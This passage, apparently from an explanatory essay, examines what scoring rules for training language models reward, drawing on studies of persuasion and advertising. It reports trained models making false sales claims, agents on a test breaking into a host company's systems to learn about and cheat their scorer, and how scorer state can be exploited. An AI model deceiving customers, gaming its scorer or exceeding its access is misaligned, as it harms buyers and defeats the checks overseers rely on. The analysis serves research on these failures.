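| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, but one trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from the reported 78 to 80. The share of Qwen's campaign statements that used populist language also rose after training, from 26.7% to 29.9%.

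The changes vary a lot in size. Each task had 1,024 test items. If GPT-4o checked one message per item, Llama's sales pitches contained only about three more misleading messages after training, which could easily be chance. Qwen's social media posts contained about 32 more false ones, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two differently trained versions of Llama. The version with the larger sales gain had a 5.7% rise in deceptive marketing.

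Success and falsehoods did not always increase together. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. Qwen's sales pitches became slightly more misleading but hardly sold any better.

El and Zou also showed people product descriptions written by Llama before and after training, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to its win rate with the simulated audience. Training on simulated customers therefore made its descriptions more persuasive to real readers too, though the study involved no actual purchases.

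The score counts the audience's choice, which is an effect of the message, but not what happens afterward. If a customer buys the watch case because she wrongly thinks it is silicone, the pitch gets full credit even if she is disappointed when it arrives.

Suppose the café owner needs an espresso machine that can make 200 cups an hour, but no machine on sale can. Suppose also that 10% of customers like her buy a machine anyway when an honest chatbot tells them this, compared with 90% when a dishonest one claims that a machine can make that many.

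| Score | Honest chatbot | Dishonest chatbot |
|---|---:|---:|
| Her rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3 | **5** |
| Sales per 100 customers | 10 | **90** |
| Average result for customers, at −1 for each unsuitable machine | **−0.1** | −0.9 |

Sales and customers' results are both downstream consequences, but the reply that leads to more sales leads to worse results for customers. That reply also gets the higher immediate rating, even though the rating doesn't depend on anything that happens after the conversation.

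### Advertisements trained on real clicks

Meta has trained a model on the behaviour of real people and tested it on a large scale. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe AdLlama, a model that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. Some advertisers had already run several versions of an ad with the same image and the same target audience. For each pair of versions, Meta knew which had the higher click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click. The researchers trained a reward model to prefer the version with more clicks, then trained AdLlama to maximise the average of

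r(x, y) − β KL − α length(y)

Here x is the original text, y is the new version and r is the reward model's score. KL measures how far AdLlama has moved from the model it started as, and α and β set how heavily the formula penalises long text and large changes.

In a ten-week trial in early 2024, 34,849 advertisers in the United States received suggestions either from AdLlama or from a model that imitated well-written ads. Advertisers with AdLlama had a click-through rate about 6.7% higher, roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%. They also created 18.5% more versions of their ads.

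AdLlama's score is output-directed, like that of the classifier trained on old drug trials, because all the clicks happened before training. The model still learned from it which words get people to click. Jiang and colleagues suggest future versions could also learn from the results of ads the model itself has written. That would make the objective world-directed.

The researchers measured clicks instead of purchases because purchases are so rare that they make a much noisier measure. The paper's main text reports no measure of the ads' accuracy or buyers' satisfaction with their purchases. The higher click rate could come from clearer writing, exaggeration, or both. Advertisers had to select each version before it ran, and an honest advertiser would reject a false claim, but advertisers are not neutral judges because they want clicks too.

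The trial is also weak evidence about the scoring rule. AdLlama differed from the other model in both its training data and its training method. Its users also gave Facebook more versions to choose between, and Facebook favours those that perform well, so some of the extra clicks may have come from the greater number of versions.

### When a system can reach its scorer

None of these models could get into the software that calculated its score, but agents with access to tools sometimes can. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in July in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents appear to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. Mother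 Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) explains that they had found ways to cheat and were trying to get the scorer to accept them.

The test was supposed to give each answer x a score f(x) that depended only on the answer. But a program usually calculates this score, so what an agent receives is closer to f(x, m), where m is the state of that program and its records. An agent that can find out about m can write answers that exploit the program's faults, and one that can change m may not need a good answer at all. Designers who define an objective in terms of the output alone therefore also have to keep the scorer out of the system's reach.

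This is easier for a system that returns a café plan and has no network access. It could still submit a plan that exploits a fault in the scorer, but it couldn't go looking for one. The July incident happened during a test, so it shows how agents behaved after training, not what training on that score would have taught them.

### Which effects the score counts

The training experiments can be arranged by the last thing that each score took into account.

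| Study | Last thing the score counted | Observed side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | A brief check of the output | Wrong outputs became more convincing |
| Williams and colleagues | In most settings, a user's reaction to the conversation | Lies about bookings and harmful encouragement |
| El and Zou | A simulated audience's choice | More false claims in most cases, fewer in one |
| Jiang and colleagues | Past clicks on similar ads | No measure of accuracy in the main text |
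| Liang and colleagues, with hindsight | Whether a purchase met the customer's need | Fewer regretted purchases |

Liang and colleagues found that scoring by effects can correct flattery. It can also reward deception. El and Zou's results are the clearest evidence of this here, although several of the increases in deception were small. These findings are compatible because a lie usually harms someone. Training discourages the lie if the score includes that harm, as it does when a customer reports that her television is unsuitable, but may encourage it if the score includes only what the speaker gains.

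Harm is harder to measure for a café plan than for a television. A customer can check a television's resolution the day it arrives, but a café owner may need two years to find out that her plan was bad, and some of the losses may fall on suppliers whom nobody asks about them. A score based on her first three months would miss most of the harm.

### What a clean comparison would need

Readers cannot rank the scoring rules from the table, because the studies also used different models, training methods and lengths of training. El and Zou made one pass through 1,024 examples, Liang and colleagues used 10,000 comparisons for each task, and Williams and colleagues trained until users' satisfaction stopped rising. A scoring rule that looks harmless after a short run might cause problems in a longer one.

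The two studies also measured different kinds of harm. Wen and colleagues counted how often people approved wrong outputs, while El and Zou used GPT-4o to find false claims. The 24-point rise after training on approval therefore can't be compared directly with the 3-point rise after training to compete for an audience. All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may respond differently to training on the same score.

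Of these studies, the one by Liang and colleagues comes closest to changing only the scoring rule, since it used the same models and tasks and varied what the judge knew when giving its rating. But with hindsight, the judge learned a fact about the product as well as an effect of the advice. The television already lacked 8K resolution before the purchase, so a judge with the list of features could have caught the lie without knowing what the customer bought. Some or all of the improvement may therefore have come from checking facts. The models that Wen and colleagues trained on correctness support this possibility, since they misled people less even though consequences didn't affect their score.

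But a check for false statements would pass a reply that is true but misleading, whereas a user rating the reply in hindsight can catch the problem. If a chatbot never mentioned that an espresso machine was too slow, the owner would give the chatbot's reply a lower rating after her first busy morning with the machine.

An experiment could separate these explanations by training four copies of one model on the same conversations, with the same method and for the same length of time. The first would learn from customers' immediate ratings, the second from sales, the third from a judge who had the list of features but was told nothing about the purchase, and the fourth from customers who had used the product. Real customers would then try all four without knowing which was which. If they regretted fewer purchases with the fourth copy than with the third, the difference would show how much training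 on customers' later experience had added to training on the product's features.
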